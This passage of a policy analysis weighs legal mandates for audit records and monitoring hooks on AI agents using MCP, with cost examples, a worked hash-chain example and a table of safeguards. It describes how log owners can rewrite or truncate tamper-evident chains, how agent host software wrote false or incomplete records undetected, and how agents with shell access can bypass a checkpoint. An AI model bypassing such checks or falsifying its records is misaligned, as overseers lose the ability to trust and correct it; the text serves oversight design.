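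| Standard hook under the deployer's control | The deployer | One deployer's records, and control of its agents if the hook is active | Also mistakes in progress, if the agent uses the protocol | Moderate, since maintainers must build the hook and deployers must run it | Tests of the software, and checks that the hook is running |
| The same hook, with disclosure on order | The deployer, plus a regulator's copies | Also the regulator's case files | Also patterns across several companies | Slightly higher, for answering orders | Penalties for failing to produce records |
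| Live remote access | The deployer and the authority | Many deployers' traffic at once | Also harms that a deployer would hide | Highest, for a secure connection that never closes | The authority can test the connection itself |

Without a mandate, a company can run agents over MCP and keep no record of what they did. *ChainWatch* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks that span several tool calls, notes that the MCP specification doesn't require audit logs of those calls. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the market won't fix this while outsiders bear the harm.

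The EU's approach to high-risk systems is roughly to require records without prescribing how they are kept. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would apply something similar to agents that shop or manage accounts for consumers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), suppliers of these agents would have to keep "real-time auditable records" and register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove them from the register. Penalties could apply for each affected user. The bill was before a Senate committee when the firm described it.

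Records are harder to require when someone runs an open-source agent on a laptop. *Right to History* (2026) points out that the EU's logging rule seems to assume a central provider that controls the log, whereas this person is developer, deployer and overseer at once. It proposes a record that the user owns. A law could also exempt private use, which would spare hobbyists but leave a gap that a careful criminal could exploit.

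*Mandato* (2026) offers another detailed design for the standard hook, besides the interceptor draft. It would place a checkpoint in MCP and require a signed document stating what the agent may do and for whom. It takes its terms from the Italian civil code's rules on acting for another person, so that lawyers and auditors already understand them. The shop could sign a document allowing refunds of up to $200, and the checkpoint would block larger ones. The design assumes that the agent can't bypass the checkpoint, but agents with shell access often can.

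The EU already has disclosure on order without a hook. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that developers of high-risk systems must keep their logs and make them available to authorities. Better software could narrow what a company hands over. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a recorder that encrypts the contents of every entry and lets the company reveal individual entries. A regulator investigating one bad refund could then check that entry without reading other customers' complaints.

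### Who favours which option?

In January 2026, NIST (2026) asked for advice on securing agents, to inform voluntary guidelines. It received more than 80 substantive comments, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*. TechNet (2026), a trade group for technology companies, wrote that developers and deployers should build in robust logging and monitoring. According to a summary by Kotz, two coalitions concerned with cybersecurity and digital identity asked for durable logs that separate what a person intended from what the agent did. These commenters support good records, but they may not support a law requiring them.

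ICLE's *Comments to NIST Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* propose that NIST define which records are needed for security, by type and sensitivity, so that other agencies can protect companies that keep them. ICLE wants this instead of a mandate.

*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), based on experience with the Agentverse platform, goes further and argues that every hosted agent should be required to have at least a log that nobody can alter and a way to bring in a human. Regulated industries could add stricter levels. The minimum is a duty to keep records, with human intervention as an extra safeguard, and it doesn't depend on any particular protocol.

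Srikumar and Nguyen want the whole industry to use a shared format for agents' records, with rules on access and retention built in from the start. This is close to the standard hook, though they present it as a matter for coordination. They urge companies to start monitoring agents according to risk without waiting for the format. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a broader statement, with contributions from more than 100 experts from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents finds regulators and standards bodies converging on records that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. It asks developers to build the logging, deployers to configure and protect it, and whoever runs the software that coordinates multiple agents to keep their records consistent. None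 of these recommendations requires the records to come from a hook in the protocol.

Senator Warner's bill combines elements of several options. Besides the records duty, it would have NIST identify open protocols for verifying an agent's identity and actions, or develop standards where none exist. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) described this provision as a way to make online services more accessible to agents, so oversight is only one of the provision's purposes.

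Of these proposals, *Law Enforcement Framework for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (M M and Bailkeri, 2026) comes closest to giving authorities access. It would split legal authorisation, collection, analysis and oversight among separate AI agents, so that none could carry out a search alone. This would make abuse by one official harder. But the results must still reach an investigator's system, and the break-in at the FBI shows that such systems are targets too.

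### When is a hook worth more than a log?

Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop could keep adequate records for $600 a year or run a standard hook for $2,000. The hook would also add $800 a year more than the records would to expected losses from break-ins. Choosing the hook therefore costs an extra

$1,400 + $800 = $2,200 a year.

If a serious accident would cost the shop and everyone else $450,000, the hook has to lower the yearly chance of one by about half a percentage point more than the records would:

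2,200 / 450,000 ≈ 0.49%.

If the accident would cost only $45,000, the required reduction is 4.9 percentage points, which is impossible when the initial chance of an accident is 2%.

A monitoring hook could be sensible for an agent that moves large sums and wasteful for one that answers questions about opening hours, even at the same company. A mandate covering only high-stakes actions would capture much of the benefit at a much lower total cost. It would also help small companies, because a hook costs them nearly as much as it costs large ones. ICLE cites surveys of EU companies under an earlier cybersecurity law in which smaller operators often spent a disproportionate amount on reporting instead of security.

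### How to detect an altered entry

Each of the four mandates depends on records that people can trust. A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable, though it can't prevent them. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash is a number calculated from data, and with a good hash function, any change to the data almost certainly produces a different number. In a chain, each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, calculates each hash from the previous hash, the entry's number and its contents.

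The version below uses a toy hash that a reader can check by hand. It multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the entry number and the refund in dollars, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from 10.

| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Hash (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | 3 × 10 + 1 + 60 = 91 | 91 |
| 2 | $6,000 | 3 × 91 + 2 + 6,000 = 6,275 | 67 |
| 3 | $45 | 3 × 67 + 3 + 45 = 249 | 55 |

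An employee who wants to hide the $6,000 refund changes it to $60.

1. Anyone who recalculates entry 2 now gets 3 × 91 + 2 + 60 = 335, which leaves 44. The log still has 67, so the check fails.
2. The employee replaces the 67 with 44. Entry 3 should now be 3 × 44 + 3 + 45 = 180, which leaves 83. The log has 55, so the check fails there instead.
3. The employee replaces the 55 with 83. The whole chain is now consistent, and a check of the log alone finds nothing wrong.
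4. An outside auditor who received the 55 on the day of the refunds compares it with the 83 and knows that somebody has rewritten the log.

With the toy hash, it is easy to change an entry without changing its hash. For example, changing the refund to $83 leaves entry 2's hash at 67. *aiAuthZ* uses SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so nobody can find a match like that in practice.

Some systems mix a secret key into each hash. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested five kinds of tampering on such a log, including changed, deleted and reordered entries, 100 times each. The checks caught all 500 attempts. That result is mathematically expected when the attacker doesn't have the key, but the company that runs the log usually has it.

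*BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on a safety system for AI agents that design DNA, explains that somebody in control of the log can still rewrite the chain or cut off its end. If the employee deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain ending in 67. The auditor therefore needs to keep the latest hash and the number of entries where the company can't change them. A law that required "tamper-evident logs" without this outside copy would give weak protection against the company itself.

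### Who else writes the record?

A hash chain can't reveal an action that the software never recorded. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a hash chain to the records kept by a coding agent's host software, then making the software write false records. The software left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model never wrote in another 14, and the chain passed its checks in all 28.

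The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Software that isn't designed to mislead can still leave gaps in its records. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, rejects any model reply that contains several tool calls, then records neither the reply nor the rejection. It lost replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs, but the saved records looked complete.

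Keeping a second record exposes alterations much better than careful reading does. When Dai and colleagues altered one part of each of 115 records, the best AI reader noticed about half of the changes, and a panel of people noticed 37%. The researchers also kept their own log of what passed between the host and the model, and automatically compared the records with it. On one set of runs, for which they had fixed the rules in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

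The standard hook, an interceptor that runs inside the shop's own client, produces another record by the same party, so the law could require one everywhere and still leave auditors with no independent record to compare. A gateway that a different team runs would be better. For refunds, the payment company already keeps an independent record, and comparing it with the shop's log might cost very little.

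*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a useful method for this comparison. Before anyone looks at the records, the company must state the policy it claims to follow, the actions and dates the claim covers, which records would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Suppose the shop claims that a staff member approved every refund above $200 in March. Its log is intact and lists 40 such refunds, all with approvals, but the payment company lists 41.

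- If the extra refund came from the agent, and a complete list of approvals doesn't include it, the claim is false. One exception is enough.
- If the list of approvals is missing for that day, or a person could have used the same account, nobody can tell from these records. The auditor should report the claim as undecidable and name the missing record.
- The claim is supported only if an independent record covers every refund and each one has a valid approval.

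Zhao proves that an auditor relying only on the company's own records can never properly reach the last verdict, because the company could have left out a refund without changing anything the auditor reads. In the proof, Zhao assumes the independent record is accurate, so the comparison would fail if the shop and the payment company worked together to hide a refund.

### Safeguards and the failures they answer

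A mandate could include safeguards against many of the known failures of wiretap systems and agent software. None of them is complete.

| Safeguard | Failure it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata by default | LiteLLM's gateway wrote customers' keys into its logs | The FBI's stolen phone numbers were metadata, and still valuable to spies |
| No remote activation | A break-in at an authority, such as the FBI's, gives no route into companies' hooks | The Athens intruders started taps by altering the switch itself |
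| Two-person approval | Insiders at Telecom Italia misused people's data | LiteLLM's October attacker acted as two engineers |
| Tamper-evident logs | After the FBI break-in, prosecutors may have to show that nobody changed the evidence | The Athens taps never appeared on the official list |
| Records of every access | Vodafone erased access logs and destroyed visitor books | OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the tests continue |
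| Short retention | Hackers reached years of information on US surveillance targets at Google | Vodafone's five-day logs were too short for investigators |
| Independent security tests before the duty starts | The NSA found security problems in every wiretap-ready switch it tested | A later update can add a flaw or malicious code |
| An expiry date | CALEA's requirements barely changed over three decades | Lawmakers may renew the law without reviewing it, and installed code may remain |

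Metadata needs more protection than the phrase "by default" suggests. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that every company involved in a task record its own part, with a shared identifier linking the records. They warn that the identifier would reveal roughly how large the task was, who took part and how they were connected. Companies already use similar traces to profile accounts, and attackers use them to plan break-ins. They suggest giving each service a different identifier, or encrypting the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can follow it. Both options are partly intended to make it harder for an auditor to trace a refund through several companies without permission.

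Approval records also need care. In Zhao's main example, an agent's chat window recorded that a user had confirmed an email, but the separate system that grants permissions had no approval for it. The confirmation showed only that someone using that account had clicked a button. For two-person approval, the system that controls access should record both approvals and exactly what each person approved. If the record reads only "export approved", nobody can tell later whether the two people agreed to release one refund or a year's worth of refunds.

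Deleting an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks the chain, but the software can still erase the message in that entry after a short time. *aiAuthZ* calculates each entry's hash from a digest of the message (another hash) instead of from the message itself, so it can erase the customer's complaint after, say, 30 days and keep proof of the agent's call and the check's decision. But somebody could work out an erased phone number from its digest by trying every possible number, so the software should add a secret random value before calculating the digest and erase that value too.

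The security tests should cover missing records as well as break-ins. Zhao suggests planting known violations, deleting some of the evidence and re-signing a shortened log, then checking whether auditors reach the right verdict or correctly report that they can't. Nobody has yet run this test on Zhao's method. It would be sensible to require the test before any duty took effect, and again after major updates.

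An expiry date can do harm if it is too close. ICLE cites a 2015 US law that protects companies when they monitor their systems and share information about cyber threats. The protections lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress extended them first to 30 January 2026 and then to 30 September 2026. A company is less likely to pay for a monitoring system if its legal protection may vanish in a few months. A five-year term, with a public review in the fourth year, would give companies more certainty and still force lawmakers to look at the evidence. The law should also require suppliers to disable the hook if the duty expires.

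### Could the permitted uses widen?

CALEA first covered telephones and was extended to broadband 11 years later without a new vote in Congress. A mandate for hooks in agent protocols might expand in the same way. Once every product has the same hook and record format, a government that requires deployers to keep records could make them disclose those records on order by changing who may ask for them. It could then get live access by adding a connection. Each step would look small, and the expensive part, the shared hooks and format, would already be built.

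Supporters can reply that the law could list who may read the records and for what purposes, and bar regulators from adding to either list. ICLE favours a similar principle for commercial use, that companies should use data only for the purpose people shared it for. The AI AGENT Act would apply part of this principle to agents' suppliers by banning them from using customers' data for advertising or profiling. Encryption with a key that only the deployer holds would add a technical barrier, although a court could order the deployer to use the key.

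A future legislature could undo any of this. A determined government could also demand access without an earlier mandate, but it would face higher costs and more resistance if every company kept different records. The lack of a common format makes oversight harder, but it also makes mass collection harder, which is a good reason to start with a duty to keep records and to require a standard hook only where the stakes justify it.

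### Would compliance become a formality?

Companies may install whatever the law requires and then ignore it. ICLE cites a study of 27 major enforcement cases in Singapore, in which logging and monitoring were among the security controls that organisations failed most often. The study covers only organisations that faced enforcement, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. ICLE also argues that companies respond to overlapping EU rules by routinely doing the minimum needed to comply, and that they may spend their monitoring budgets on legally required logs instead of the signals most useful for security.

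Certification could make this worse. Under the AI AGENT Act, a supplier with a certificate from a recognised body would be presumed to comply, though the FTC could rebut that presumption. This would make compliance cheaper, but some suppliers would do little beyond what they need to get the certificate.

The best way to catch companies that install a monitoring hook but leave it unconfigured is to test results. An inspector could ask a shop to have a test agent request a $6,000 refund, then see whether anyone stops it and how quickly the shop can produce the record. There is also some evidence that mandates can improve security. The EU surveys that ICLE cites found that duties to report incidents were associated with better detection and response, though they can't show that the duties were the cause.

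Penalties have to cover missing records too. If a missing log only prevents auditors from deciding a claim, a company with something to hide benefits from losing it. Zhao recommends that auditors report a lost log as a failure in its own right, and a law could impose a fine for it.

### Would a law freeze the protocol?

A law passed in early 2026 might reasonably have required monitors to group an agent's calls by MCP's session number, or to collect server messages through its Logging feature. By the end of July, MCP had removed the session number and deprecated Logging, so companies would have had to choose between adopting the new version and complying with the law.

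The standards for records are also unsettled. According to Zhao, international and European standards for AI logging were still awaiting final approval in September. An IETF working group's draft on agent identity lists seven fields that every audit record should contain, but leaves out the details of the action, such as an email's recipient. If a law had adopted that list, the shop could have complied while logging a refund without its amount. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a security standard from OWASP, a non-profit group, under which records should include those details, along with who approved the action and what was decided. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the field names in their examples as placeholders.

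Lawmakers could state what the records must show and let a standards body choose the format. The AI AGENT Act gives part of this job to NIST. CALEA used the same approach, and the dispute over its industry standard delayed compliance for years.

To avoid that delay, the law could begin by requiring every company to record a few facts: what the agent did, with which details, when, for whom, and who approved it. Companies could use any format at first. Once a standard had passed testing, following it would count as compliance, and the law could require a hook for the highest-stakes actions. The early records would be harder to compare across companies, and some companies would have to rebuild their systems later. Those drawbacks are probably smaller than the harm from writing an unfinished interface into law.
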